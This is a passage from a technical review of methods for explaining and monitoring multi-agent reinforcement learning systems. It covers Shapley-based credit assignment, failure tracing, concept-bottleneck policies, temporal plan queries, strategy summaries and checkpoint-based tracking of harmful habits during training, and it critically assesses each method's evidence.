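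The researchers acknowledge that their shares are averages over many runs and cannot explain one run or one action. Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the Shapley value to that case. In their sepsis example, overriding the AI assistant had part of its effect through what the clinician and the assistant did afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide this part by letting v(S) be the effect when only the agents in S respond to the override and the others act as recorded. The Shapley formula then gives the clinician and the assistant each a share.

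### MACIE and its measure of emergence

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines Shapley values with a causal model and a measure of emergence. The method first uses records of the agents' behaviour to model how states, actions and results depend on one another. It then replaces all of one agent's actions with random ones and uses the model to simulate how everything else would respond. The agent's interventional score is the actual result minus the average simulated result. For the storeroom with idle stand-ins, this score would be 10 for A and 0 for B and C, the same as in the simple calculation. MACIE can therefore also calculate Shapley values.

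The measure of emergence, called the Synergy Index, compares the group's result Y with the sum ΣYᵢ of the results that each agent achieves when all the others are random:

SI = (Y − ΣYᵢ) / max(Y, ΣYᵢ)

In the storeroom no robot earns anything alone, so the index is (10 − 0)/10 = 1. If three robots each lifted their own light box, the index would be 0.

Weinberg tested the method on 90 episodes in four small environments. He reports an index of 0.461 for three agents that had to spread out over three landmarks and 0.335 for three traffic lights, and interprets both as evidence that the agents achieved more together than separately. The index was −0.099 for two agents crossing a grid and −1 for two predators.

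But the sign of the index reverses its meaning when results are negative. If a group scores −12 and its members' separate results add up to −10, the group has done worse, yet the index is (−2)/(−10) = +0.2. The average result was −73.4 in the landmark task and −4.5 in the traffic task, so by the formula as printed, the two positive values indicate the opposite of what Weinberg concludes. Every agent also had a negative score in both tasks, which means random actions would have done better.

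MACIE's score for pairs of agents has a similar fault. It subtracts both agents' interventional scores from what the team loses when both are replaced. If two agents earn 10 together and nothing apart, the team loses 10, each agent scores 10, and the result is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10. MACIE would therefore classify the agents as interfering with each other, although neither can earn anything without the other.

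In the grid task, the agent that more often chose the best action had the higher score, 5.33 compared with 4.87, which is the one result in the method's favour. However, the agents in the experiments all followed preset rules with a fixed level of skill, so there was no learned joint behaviour to explain. The tests also involved only two or three agents, which makes 4 or 8 possible coalitions. Weinberg sampled 12 to 15, more than exist, so the tests give little evidence of how well sampling works in larger groups. His claim that MACIE is 50 to 100 times faster than existing causal methods relies on estimated running times for the other methods. On this evidence, MACIE is not yet a reliable way of measuring the quantities it proposes.

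### Tracing a failure to its first agent

A share also doesn't show where a failure started. If robot 1 goes wrong and robot 2 drops the box in response, robot 2 may look like the cause. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method for finding the agent that went wrong first, assuming there is only one.

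The first stage checks at every step how sensitive each agent's policy is to small changes in what it observes. Let J be the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to its preferred action, so J is 0.105 if that probability is 90 per cent. The method changes the observation o by a small amount η and compares the new value of J with the value that one would predict from its slope:

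L = J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o) · η]

For example, if the slope predicts that J will rise to 0.12 but it rises to 0.69, L is the difference, 0.57. At a J of 0.69, the probability of the preferred action has dropped to 50 per cent. A large L means that a tiny change in the observation can change the agent's behaviour considerably. The researchers record each agent's normal range of L in runs without a fault. When a run fails, they provisionally treat the first agent whose L leaves its range by a clear margin as the source of the failure.

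This agent may only have been the first to react visibly. The second stage therefore uses the critic, the network that estimates an agent's return from the actions of all agents. For a flagged agent i and another agent j, it calculates

D = gᵀHg

where g contains the first derivatives of agent i's estimated loss with respect to agent j's action, and H contains the second derivatives. If D is positive, the harm to agent i grows faster and faster as agent j's action moves further in the most harmful direction. If D is negative, the harm levels off.

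For each other agent, the method then adds up how far that agent's L was from its normal value in the steps just before the alarm. It counts only steps with a positive D and gives recent steps more weight. It treats the agent with the highest total as the new suspect and repeats the search. It stops when no other agent has a notable total, or when the search would return to an agent it has already visited. The last agent in the chain is the presumed source. The method also draws a graph with arrows that show which agents affected which others, how strongly and when.

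In one run with five agents, the researchers interfered with agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The first alarm came from agent 1 at step 7. The second stage traced the problem back to agent 3, even though agent 3's L had hardly risen.

Shefin and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task and a StarCraft II battle. They used 500 navigation episodes with teams of three, 500 with teams of five, and 100 episodes of the battle, which had three units on each side. They caused each failure by making one agent choose its worst action. The agents had learned with MADDPG or with HATRPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policies.

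| Task | Learning algorithm | Correct after first stage | False first alarms corrected | Correct after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Navigation, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Navigation, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Navigation, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
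| StarCraft II | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time with three agents and 20 per cent with five, so these are good results. Most of the accuracy comes from the first stage. The fourth column covers corrections only in cases where an agent further down the chain triggered the first alarm. In StarCraft with MADDPG, the second stage corrected 70.8 per cent of these cases, but overall accuracy rose by only 4.2 percentage points. Most of the first-stage errors there must have been of another kind, unless the second stage also overturned some correct verdicts.

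The evidence for the arrows in the graph is less consistent. To test them, the researchers made the same attack at moments when the critic indicated strong, accelerating influence and at moments when it did not. If the critic is accurate, attacks at the moments of strong influence should destabilise the other agent for longer. They did so in 71 to 82 per cent of comparisons in the navigation task, but in only 54.5 and 59.7 per cent in StarCraft, where chance would give 50 per cent.

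All the failures in these tests were simulated attacks on a single agent, but much of the harmful behaviour in groups has no such source. When two agents jam in a doorway, neither has malfunctioned, and two sellers that keep prices high are both doing what they learned to do. A harmful habit that develops in training is likely to be present in the runs from which the method learns what is normal, so the method would not flag it. The method is therefore better suited to detecting sabotage and breakdowns than emergent behaviour. It also requires access to the agents' networks and a critic, which an outside auditor may not have.

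### What a share leaves out

We can't learn what the agents did together from each agent's share of the result or from the name of the first faulty agent. When two identical sellers keep prices high, for example, the Shapley value assigns each seller half of the extra amount that buyers pay. The split is the same whether the cause is a learned threat or a missed opportunity, even though the two need different remedies.

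Heuillet and colleagues take the nearly equal shares of five agents in Harvest as a sign of cooperation. The agents may have been cooperating, but five agents that each picked apples in their own corner and ignored the others would also have equal shares. Poupart and colleagues point out that there are no known correct explanations to check such methods against, so a plausible interpretation of the numbers can easily be mistaken for a finding.

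Interaction indices recover some of the missing information. They measure how much the presence of one agent changes what another contributes. For agents i and j and a coalition S without them, this change is

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of Δ(S) over all such coalitions. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which takes the definition from Grabisch and Roubens (1999), gives each coalition the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)!. A positive index means that the two agents complement each other, and a negative one means that each makes the other less necessary.

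With three robots, S is either empty or contains the third robot, and each case has a weight of one half. For A and B, Δ is 10 without C, since neither earns anything alone. With C present it is 10 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 0, because A can already lift the box with C. The index is therefore 5, and it is also 5 for A and C. For B and C, Δ is 0 without A and 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10 with A, which gives −5. The positive indices reflect A's need for a partner, and the negative index reflects that B and C can replace each other. This can't be inferred from the shares of 6.67, 1.67 and 1.67, because three robots that worked in separate rooms and earned those amounts independently would have the same shares but interaction indices of 0.

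*Det-MASO* (2026) applies the index to a trained group of agents that generate factors for an investment portfolio. A scheduler combines the agents' outputs in a weighted average. To remove an agent, the researchers drop its output and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. They chose this over equal weights because the system never weights its agents equally. This method avoids much of the difficulty with removal because it needs no stand-in for the missing agent, but it works only because the outputs are averaged. The group is small enough to calculate the index exactly from all coalitions.

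The index for a pair is still an average, so two agents that need each other in one coalition and obstruct each other in another may have an index of 0. It can also miss patterns that depend on particular groups of three or more. Including these groups quickly increases the number of indices, since twenty agents form 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three. An index of 5 for A and B could arise because A signals to B, because B watches A, or because both have learned to lift on the same count. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the agents' behaviour or testing their networks for concepts such as "the other robot has gripped".

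## Describing a group's strategy in terms people can check

If robot B's network contained a quantity that represented "the other robot has gripped", a developer could change it by hand to find out whether B watches robot A or simply counts. B must have been watching A if it then lifted at the wrong moment, and was probably counting if it carried on as before.

### Acting through named concepts

Grupen and colleagues designed agents that allow this kind of change. Their concept bottleneck policy splits agent i's policy into two parts:

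ĉᵢ = f(oᵢ), then aᵢ ~ π(ĉᵢ)

The first part, f, turns the observation oᵢ into estimates ĉᵢ of concepts that a person has listed beforehand, such as each teammate's position and orientation. The second part chooses the action aᵢ from these estimates alone. During training, the simulator supplies the true values of the concepts, and the agent minimises

L = L_RL + λL_C

where L_RL is the usual loss for earning reward, L_C is the error in the concept estimates, and λ sets how much that error counts.

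After training, the researchers overwrite an estimate with a fixed value, let the agents continue and measure how far the reward drops. Grupen tried this on ten trained policies in a game where two agents fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it. One kitchen had ingredients and tools on both sides, so the agents could either cooperate or cook separately. In one pair, the first agent carried tomatoes to the pot while the second fetched dishes and delivered the soup. When Grupen overwrote all of these agents' estimates about each other, their reward collapsed. Another pair had learned to cook on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same change did not reduce their reward.

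Grupen then overwrote the cooperating agents' estimates with a fixed value, one estimate at a time, and only changing the teammate's orientation made a difference. The fixed value might have disrupted the network because it was unusual, so he repeated the test with orientations that agents had shown, and the result held. When he trained new agents without orientation among their concepts, they relied on whether the teammate was carrying soup. He considers this reliance on a single signal brittle, and suggests that it helps explain why such agents often fail with new partners.

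To find lazy agents, Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates about itself. An agent can't do useful work without a correct estimate of its own position, so the reward should drop if the agent was contributing. In a pair with one agent that never moved, the reward stayed the same. In a pair that shared a workspace but had only one productive agent, the reward dropped slightly. This test leaves the agent in place, whereas Heuillet and colleagues found their idle apple picker by replacing agents with stand-ins.

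The same method can reveal agents' roles. In two-against-two Capture the Flag, the red team went from losing points to winning them at around the 55th checkpoint. For one red agent, only its estimates of itself, one blue opponent and its own team's flag mattered, while for the other, the estimates of all the agents and both flags did. Grupen inferred that the first was defending and the second attacking, and watching the game confirmed this.

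With more agents, the effects of overwriting are harder to interpret one by one, so Grupen also looks for concepts whose overwriting has similar effects. His example is a game in which agents 1 and 2 each choose one of two levers and receive 1 point for the correct one. If both choose correctly, agent 1 then chooses between two doors for another point. Randomising agent 1's choice of door lowers its score by half a point on average, and so does randomising agent 2's choice of lever, because half the time agent 1 never reaches the doors. The method therefore links the two choices. In Clean Up, a game that involves removing pollution, it linked agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution with its estimate of agent 4's orientation. Such a link is only a hint that the agents depend on each other, since unrelated changes can also have similar effects.

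A drop in reward is easier to interpret than no drop. If two concepts carry the same information, overwriting either may change nothing, just as removing robot B changes nothing while C is there. Agents can also coordinate without observing each other. In another of Grupen's experiments, three pursuers that could not see one another learned to approach an evader from different sides, each always taking the same side. They could catch an evader slightly faster than themselves, which pursuers that ran straight at it could not do. These pursuers have no estimates of their teammates to overwrite, so the test would classify them as independent, as it would two robots that lift on the count of twenty.

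How much performance drops depends on λ. Grupen and colleagues report that their agents performed as well as ordinary ones, and the cooking tests used λ = 0.1. Performance fell when λ was above 0.75. At 5 or more, the agents earned no reward except in the simplest kitchen, because they learned to estimate the concepts instead of learning to cook.

The list of concepts must also contain everything the agents need for the task. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) relax this requirement by adding a second channel that lets other information bypass the concepts. They tested both designs in a game of tag between teams of two, three or five robots. The defenders learned, while the attackers moved at random or swept along the left or right side. Without the second channel, the defenders' concepts included the attackers'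 strategy, which attacker to pursue, whether it was in range, and the position and orientation of every attacker. Adding the channel allowed them to leave out position and orientation. They expect a larger second channel to make the concepts less informative about the agent's decisions, but left a full test to later work.

Zabounidis and colleagues also used overwriting to correct agents while they were acting. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on four small real robots. The robots misjudged some concepts because their sensors and movements differed from the simulated ones, and replacing the wrong estimates with correct ones reduced the errors. A person could prevent harm this way without knowing how the agents had learned their strategy, but would have to notice the mistake in time and know the right value.

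### Concepts that nobody named

A list of concepts includes only those its author thought of. Few people would have listed "standing on a box" before the hide-and-seek experiment. A list also doesn't help when the important information is outside an agent's view, such as when robot 1 stops because of a robot that only robot 2 can see.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, address both problems with agents that develop their own concepts. A network first summarises what an agent has observed and done so far. From this summary it fills a fixed number of slots, each with one vector c⁺ for "present", another, c⁻, for "absent" and a probability p that the concept is present. The resulting concept is

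c = pc⁺ + (1 − p)c⁻

The concepts of all the agents then go into a second network, which compresses them into a short vector z and learns to reconstruct the complete state of the game from it. This encourages the agents' concepts to contain, between them, what the whole team needs to know. From z, each agent calculates how relevant each of its concepts is by itself (α) and in combination with other agents' concepts (β). The estimated value of an action is then

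Q = w · Σ(αₖ + βₖ)cₖ + b

where the sum runs over the agent's concepts and the network learns w and b. Two additions help training. Each agent must be able to reconstruct its own observation from its concepts, which ties them to something observable, and it earns a temporary bonus for reaching situations in which it predicted the next concepts badly.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a food-collecting game and several StarCraft battles, with five random seeds each. It generally matched or outperformed the alternatives. In one very hard battle, the agents won more than 90 per cent of games, but they performed much worse with 8 concepts each than with 16 or 24. Strong play may therefore require more concepts than a person can easily follow.

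The concepts start without names. To interpret them, the researchers measured how strongly each one affected the reconstruction of each observed feature, such as an enemy's state, and assigned each feature to a single concept. In one battle, concept 9 corresponded to a particular enemy and became more active as the agents began to counter-attack. Agent 1 divided its attention almost equally between its two teammates at the start of the battle. After the counter-attack began, agent 3 chased an enemy while agent 1 supported it from a distance, and the weight that agent 1 gave to agent 3 rose to 0.541.

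This is weaker evidence than Grupen's. The matching procedure assigns every feature to a concept even if no concept represents it well, and a shift from about 0.50 to 0.54 is small. The main experiments do not test whether overwriting concept 9 stops the counter-attack. Calculating z also requires every agent's concepts, so the agents apparently have to share them while acting. If so, the method solves the problem of local views largely by giving each agent more than its local view. That may still help explain why robot 1 stopped, because the hidden robot's influence would appear as a weight in robot 1's own calculation.

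### Asking why a plan did not happen

People who work alongside a group of robots may care more about tasks than concepts. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) presents a method that lets a user propose a sequence of tasks and ask why the agents did not follow it. In the main example, robots II and III put out a fire, I and II remove an obstacle, and I and III rescue a victim. A user might ask why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle first, after which robot II would fight the fire alone.

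The method first runs the trained agents many times and records which agents have completed which tasks. Each combination becomes a state in a simplified model, and the frequencies of the observed changes become its transition probabilities. The user's question becomes a formula:

P>0[◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇τ₂)]

Here τ₁ is "I and II remove the obstacle", τ₂ is "II fights the fire alone", ◇ means "eventually" and P>0 means "with probability above zero". Longer plans add more tasks in the same way. A model checker, a program that searches a model exhaustively, then looks for any path on which the tasks happen in this order.

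If a plan appears impossible, the recorded runs may be incomplete, so the method starts up to ten new runs from states that fit the plan so far, giving priority to states it has rarely sampled. If the plan still appears impossible, the method finds the first task that fails and compares the states in which agents completed it with all the others. A standard procedure for simplifying logical expressions finds the shortest description of the difference, and a template turns it into a sentence. The method then corrects the plan and checks it again, repeating this until no task fails.

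Suppose the user wants robots I and II to remove the obstacle first, then robot I alone to rescue the victim, and then robots II and III to fight the fire. The first explanation is that the robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle. The rescue still fails after the order is corrected. The second explanation is that robot I needs robot III's help.

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on search and rescue, food collection, a warehouse and a grid world in which some agents stand on pressure plates to keep doors open for others. Only the grid world had as many as nine agents. Checking a possible plan took at most 24.4 seconds, and explaining an impossible one took up to 126.8 seconds, with nine agents and three failures. The size of the model matters more than the number of agents. Nine agents with five tasks could produce 2⁴⁵ combinations of completed tasks, about 35 trillion,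 but the trained agents behaved so uniformly that their model had only 132 states. The model for four warehouse agents with eight tasks had 1,089 states. A large group with more varied behaviour could be much harder to check.

In a user study, 88 people read explanations of why one plan had failed and then judged whether another would work. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the new method's explanations and 0.6 with those from an adapted single-agent method. The single-agent method explained only the first failure and could miss the need for a partner, so its explanations sometimes left out information people needed to answer. Participants also rated the new explanations significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and usefulness in answering the questions, but not for completeness or for showing how reliable or trustworthy the robots were.

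An auditor could use the same method to ask whether a dangerous sequence is possible. A negative answer holds only with high probability, because the model is built from a sample of runs. Boggess and colleagues state that a positive answer is always correct. But the model does not record where the robots are or the order in which they completed earlier tasks, so a path through it might combine parts of different runs. Replaying the sequence with the real agents would be a sensible check. The method recognises a task by the reward the agents receive for completing it. In the storeroom, the agents receive no reward for swinging the box across the walkway, so an auditor would have to add this to the model as an event before asking about it.

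### Condensing long episodes

Someone who doesn't know which sequence to ask about may want a summary of what the agents usually do. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, produced such summaries for four siege tanks in StarCraft. They stored the tanks' actions in a memory network that groups similar events and similar episodes, then read out the typical actions for successive intervals of time. Finally, they kept only significant joint actions and merged repetitions. One winning episode of 254 steps became 60 intervals, and the printed summary has 26 entries, such as "north" or "attack enemy 1". In a survey, participants' overall agreement on the quality of the explanations was 86.67 per cent for a simple battle and 83.33 per cent for a longer mission.

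The same group later extended this method in *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) and tested whether its summaries contain what the agents need to win. They recorded 1,000 episodes in each of four tasks. In one task, four tanks fight an equal enemy on the way to a target. According to the summary of their strategy, the tanks move away from the enemy, spread out to the north and south, move away again, advance, and then destroy the enemies one at a time in the order 1, 4, 2, 3.

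The researchers then had the tanks follow this list of moves instead of their learned policy. The tanks won 93.2 per cent of games, compared with 93.7 per cent under the learned policy. Changing one direction in the step where the tanks spread out reduced the win rate to 88.1 per cent, and removing the spreading out altogether reduced it to 19.8 per cent. These results show that the list describes an effective strategy and that spreading out matters to it, which people could not have learned just by finding the explanation convincing.

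However, the researchers describe this battle as having little randomness, so a fixed timetable can work. Two of the other tasks are highly random, and the paper reports no replay results for them. The timetable contains no conditions, so a user can't predict from it what the tanks would do if the enemy came from another side. MEASE also discards actions that fewer than two agents perform in an interval. This keeps the summary short, but it may leave out a dangerous action by a single agent, or a division of labour in which every agent does something different.

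A policy graph preserves some of the conditions under which an agent acts. Each node is a type of situation that a person has defined, and each arrow shows an action, how often the agent took it and what situation followed. Suppose robot 2 reached the box before robot 1 had gripped it on 100 occasions, and waited on 97 of them. The node for that situation would then have an outgoing arrow labelled "wait, 0.97". Wai and colleagues cite work by Domènech i Vila and others (2024) that used a policy graph to explain a trained agent in a cooperative multi-agent environment. Boggess and colleagues use a similar simplified model, but its nodes are sets of completed tasks for the whole group. A graph for a single agent includes its partners only as part of the situation, so it can show that robot 2 waits for robot 1 but not why robot 1 grips when it does.

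The MEASE survey also shows the limits of asking people for their opinions. Its 31 participants watched ten episodes with and without explanations, and the median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. One question was whether the explanation contained accurate information, but they could only judge whether it matched what they saw on screen, so the replay test is much better evidence of accuracy.

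### Readable designs or ordinary networks

Temporal queries and summaries use only the agents' behaviour, so they work with any kind of network. Whether an agent is designed to be readable or explained afterwards matters to researchers who want to know what happens inside it.

Poupart and colleagues favour direct analysis partly because developers can apply it during or after training, including to systems they can no longer redesign. They add that designing agents to be readable often reduces performance and fails to capture emergent behaviour. However, Grupen and colleagues found no loss of performance with a suitable λ, and Zabounidis and colleagues report that their concept policies did better than ordinary ones at tag. Both studies used small groups, two cooks in one and teams of at most five robots in the other, so they don't answer the objection that readable designs scale poorly.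 The objection about emergent behaviour is stronger, because a list of concepts may leave out the one that a new strategy depends on.

Sun and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that explanations of trained networks are approximate, can take a lot of computation and may be wrong. The concern is reasonable, but it also applies to their own method, because they interpret its concepts only after training.

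The main advantage of a concept bottleneck is that the policy has to use the concepts to choose every action. With an ordinary network, researchers who find a concept with a probe must still test whether the policy uses it. They can do this with activation patching, copying internal activations from one run into another to see whether the action changes. But they must first find where the network stores the information, and they may miss a second copy elsewhere. A bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the named concepts fully explain an action, either. Its concept estimates can carry extra information that their names don't suggest, a problem known as concept leakage, and a second channel like the one in the tag experiments lets information bypass the concepts altogether.

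A developer who is about to train a small group of agents for a well-understood task has good reason to use a bottleneck, because it gives her concepts that she can overwrite and the loss in performance can be small. An auditor who receives agents that are already trained doesn't have this option and must rely on their behaviour or on direct analysis.

Direct analysis of groups has had less testing. The examples Poupart and colleagues cited in 2025 were Shapley values and methods that extract a simpler, readable policy from trained agents. The SHAP analysis of the herd by Mi and colleagues is a later example. Poupart and colleagues describe their own suggestions as speculative. One is to identify teams from the weights of the network that combines the agents' value estimates during training. Another, based on work that changed a single agent's goals, is to adjust agents' internal activations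 so that a swarm cooperates more or divides its goals better. A third is to fit probes to every agent throughout training, to detect when the group gains or loses a capability.

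## Tracking how agents change during training as a safety measure

Developers could monitor a group of agents during training, notice when a harmful habit starts to form, and intervene before the agents have fully learned it. Poupart and colleagues suggest doing this by fitting probes to every agent throughout training. Most developers already track the reward, so this extra monitoring is only worthwhile if it reveals something that the reward doesn't.

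### What the reward curve leaves out

A reward curve plots the agents' average return against the amount of training. A rising curve means the agents are getting better at whatever the reward measures, but it does not show how. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain was the other's loss, so an average over both teams would have shown little of the six phases. The curve can also rise when agents learn something harmful, such as when two sellers learn to keep prices high or two storeroom robots learn to swing the box across the walkway.

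Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, tried out three other measurements on cooperative agents. Policy entropy measures how widely an agent spreads its choices:

H(πᵢ) = −Σ πᵢ(a | o) log πᵢ(a | o)

The sum runs over all actions a that agent i can take after the observation o. A robot that chooses each of its six actions equally often has an entropy of 1.79. If it chooses one action 95 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, its entropy is 0.28. An agent with high entropy is usually still exploring, while one with low entropy has usually settled on a behaviour, which may be good or bad.

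Agent update divergence compares the agent's current policy πᵢ with its previous one, πᵢ′:

D = Σ πᵢ(a | o) log [πᵢ(a | o) / πᵢ′(a | o)]

D is 0 if the update changed nothing. Suppose a robot that used to step left 95 per cent of the time and right 5 per cent now does the reverse. Its entropy is the same as before, but D is 2.65.

The task-switching measure uses test runs instead of training. It counts how often an agent chose each action and converts the counts into shares with the softmax function, which makes each share proportional to e raised to the power of the count. As printed, this formula greatly exaggerates small differences. For example, if an agent chose one action 30 times and another 25 times, their shares would be 99.3 and 0.7 per cent.

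Khlifi and colleagues compared several learning algorithms on two kinds of task, with ten random seeds each. In the foraging tasks, agents of different levels collect food on a grid, and they can collect an item only if their combined level is at least as high as the item's. The MAA2C algorithm almost always earned higher returns than MAPPO, but the returns alone did not explain why. In the runs that the researchers examined, one for each algorithm, the MAA2C agents changed slowly at first and then a great deal, while becoming more certain of their choices. The MAPPO agents seem to have been stuck with a poor policy for more than a million steps. MAPPO limits how far each update can move the policy, and the researchers suspect that this limit caused the problem, but they did not test this by varying the limit.

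In the warehouse tasks, robots fetch requested shelves and earn a reward only when they deliver one. Agents trained by Q-learning learned almost nothing there, which earlier researchers attributed to how rare the reward was. Khlifi and colleagues noticed that the successful agents relied heavily on one particular action and the Q-learning agents did not. They suggest that the Q-learning agents, which reuse stored experience, seldom encountered that action in the right situations. They may be right, but agents that fail to learn a task differ from successful ones in many ways, so this difference may not be the cause.

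The diagnostics revealed things that the returns did not, but mostly about agents that learned badly, and agents can also learn a harmful habit very well. None of the three numbers depends on what the actions do, so D is 2.65 whether the robot now steps around a shelf or into the walkway. Developers who want to track harm have to measure the specific behaviour they are worried about.

### From saved copies to a cause

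Suppose a developer wants to know whether the storeroom robots are starting to use the walkway, and which of them is responsible. She saves a checkpoint of each robot at regular intervals, along with the state of the learning algorithm, so that she can later resume training from any checkpoint. She chooses a fixed set of test situations, which should include some that are rare in training but matter for safety, such as a person standing in the walkway. She also chooses a few fixed partners, which can be saved copies of the other robot. If robot 1 starts to behave differently with the same partner in the same situations, a change in the partner cannot be the reason.

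At each checkpoint, the developer measures what the robots do, for instance how often the box crosses the walkway. She can also use probes to measure what their networks represent, such as whether the other end of the box is moving left. She should refit each probe at every checkpoint, because training can move information from one part of a network to another, and an old probe would then fail even though the information is still there.

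Chance makes all these measurements uncertain. If the true rate is 10 per cent, 100 test runs will typically give a figure between 7 and 13 per cent, so a rise of three points could easily be chance. The developer therefore looks for changes much larger than the usual differences between neighbouring checkpoints. When she finds one, she pairs old and new copies of the robots to find out which robot's change caused it.

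The scores in the following table are invented. They show the percentage of test runs in which the box crosses the walkway, for every pairing of four checkpoints of robot 1 with four of robot 2.

| | Robot 2, checkpoint 1 | Robot 2, checkpoint 2 | Robot 2, checkpoint 3 | Robot 2, checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, checkpoint 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Robot 1, checkpoint 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
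| Robot 1, checkpoint 3 | 38 | 40 | 41 | 79 |
| Robot 1, checkpoint 4 | 39 | 40 | 42 | 80 |

In training, each robot practises with the current version of the other, so a developer who watched only the training would see just the figures on the diagonal (2, 3, 41 and 80 per cent). She would know that the habit was growing but not which robot had changed.

Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the rate rises from 3 to 41 per cent. Replacing only robot 1 with its newer copy raises it to 40 per cent, while replacing only robot 2 leaves it at 3, so nearly all of the increase comes from the change in robot 1. Between checkpoints 3 and 4, the rate rises from 41 to 80 per cent. Replacing only robot 1 raises it to 42 per cent, while replacing only robot 2 raises it to 79, so nearly all of this increase comes from the change in robot 2.

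However, robot 2's change does little harm by itself. With robot 1 from checkpoint 2, it raises the rate only from 3 to 6 per cent. One possible explanation is that robot 1 learned to head for the short way, while robot 2 at first often pulled back and later learned to follow. A developer who tested robot 2 only with an early copy of robot 1 would have missed the danger, so the fixed partners should include recent copies as well as old ones. She should also record how often each pair lifts the box. Otherwise she might think a pair is safe when the robots just can't work together because they are unfamiliar with each other.

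Swapping partners shows which robot's change raised the rate, but not why that robot changed. Robot 1 may have started to take the short way because robot 2 became a more reliable partner. To test this, the developer can return both robots to an earlier checkpoint, stop robot 2 from learning and train robot 1 again with several random seeds. If robot 1 still learns to take the short way, it did not need robot 2 to change further.

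### What researchers have found by tracking

The main precedent for probing throughout training is a study of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by self-play, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted probes for many human chess concepts, from the existence of a passed pawn to the evaluation of the whole position. They did this for every block of layers in the network and at many checkpoints. Each probe was linear:

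ĉ = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations at one point in the network, and ĉ is the probe's estimate of the concept. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that ĉ comes close to the true value. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the concepts from the network's input. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input, which indicates that the network had computed something relevant to them.

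Many of the concepts appeared at about the same time early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. Early on, its evaluation of a position depended mainly on material (the pieces each side had left). King safety and piece mobility became important only much later. The concepts developed very similarly in a second training run.

The researchers also tracked how AlphaZero's preferred moves changed in a fixed set of positions, so they carried out much of the procedure described above. But they were studying how it learned, not looking for harmful behaviour. They also had an advantage that few other tasks offer, because chess engines already calculate many of the concepts that matter in chess. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes, too, show only a correlation.

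*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for groups that doesn't need a list of concepts. It learns from recordings of behaviour alone to cluster what the whole group does and, separately, what each agent does. The researchers used it to detect points in training at which behaviour changed, and to tell apart policies that others had already trained for hide-and-seek. An auditor who has only recordings could use this method, because it doesn't require the agents' networks or any knowledge of how they learned. However, it too describes learning, and somebody still has to decide whether a new cluster is harmful. If all the agents keep learning, the recordings also don't show whose change mattered, as with the diagonal of the invented table.

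Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, make the strongest claim about early detection. They trained agents to attack simulated computer networks and recorded signals from the learning process. One of these is the temporal-difference error:

error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The temporal-difference error is the difference between the return an agent expected from an action and the return it expects after receiving the reward and reaching the next state. Prioritised replay, a common technique, makes an agent relearn most often from past experiences with large errors, which is supposed to speed up learning. Goel and colleagues found that it could instead make learning worse in large networks, and that the overall reward did not show this. They also tracked how agents became stuck repeating a few actions. For example, an attacking agent can raise its reward by repeating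 connections that do nothing to advance the attack.

Goel and colleagues report that such signals appear well before the problems affect the reward. This is encouraging, but the problems were poor learning by agents that were supposed to attack, so the study does not show that the signals would reveal an agent becoming harmful against its designers' wishes. They also acknowledge that they worked only in simulation, focused on single agents and have not yet tested the method with practitioners.

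Veronese and colleagues applied their logical rules to checkpoints from the whole of training. Their activation rate is the share of an agent's actions that the rules would also have produced. In the warehouse task, it rose from about 8 to almost 30 per cent. The rules for loading a shelf improved considerably, while those for moving around hardly did. To compare what two sets of rules imply in the same situation, the researchers calculate

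δ = 1 − |A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂|

where A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions that the rules allow. If one set of rules allows "forward" and "load" and the other only "load", they share one action out of two, so δ is 0.5. These distances kept changing after the reward had levelled off, which suggests that the agents were still changing their strategies. But even the final rules in the warehouse task matched less than a third of the agents' actions, so part of the change may have been in the rules and not in the policies.

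In a second task, two agents guarded a target against an adversary that did not know which of two landmarks was the target. At some point in training, the adversary almost stopped moving up or down. Veronese and colleagues attribute this partly to the guards, which had learned to cover both landmarks. Pairing the adversary from late in training with guards from early in training could test this explanation. If the adversary moved up and down again, the guards would be the likely cause. The study describes how the agents learned, but it does not catch any harmful behaviour early.

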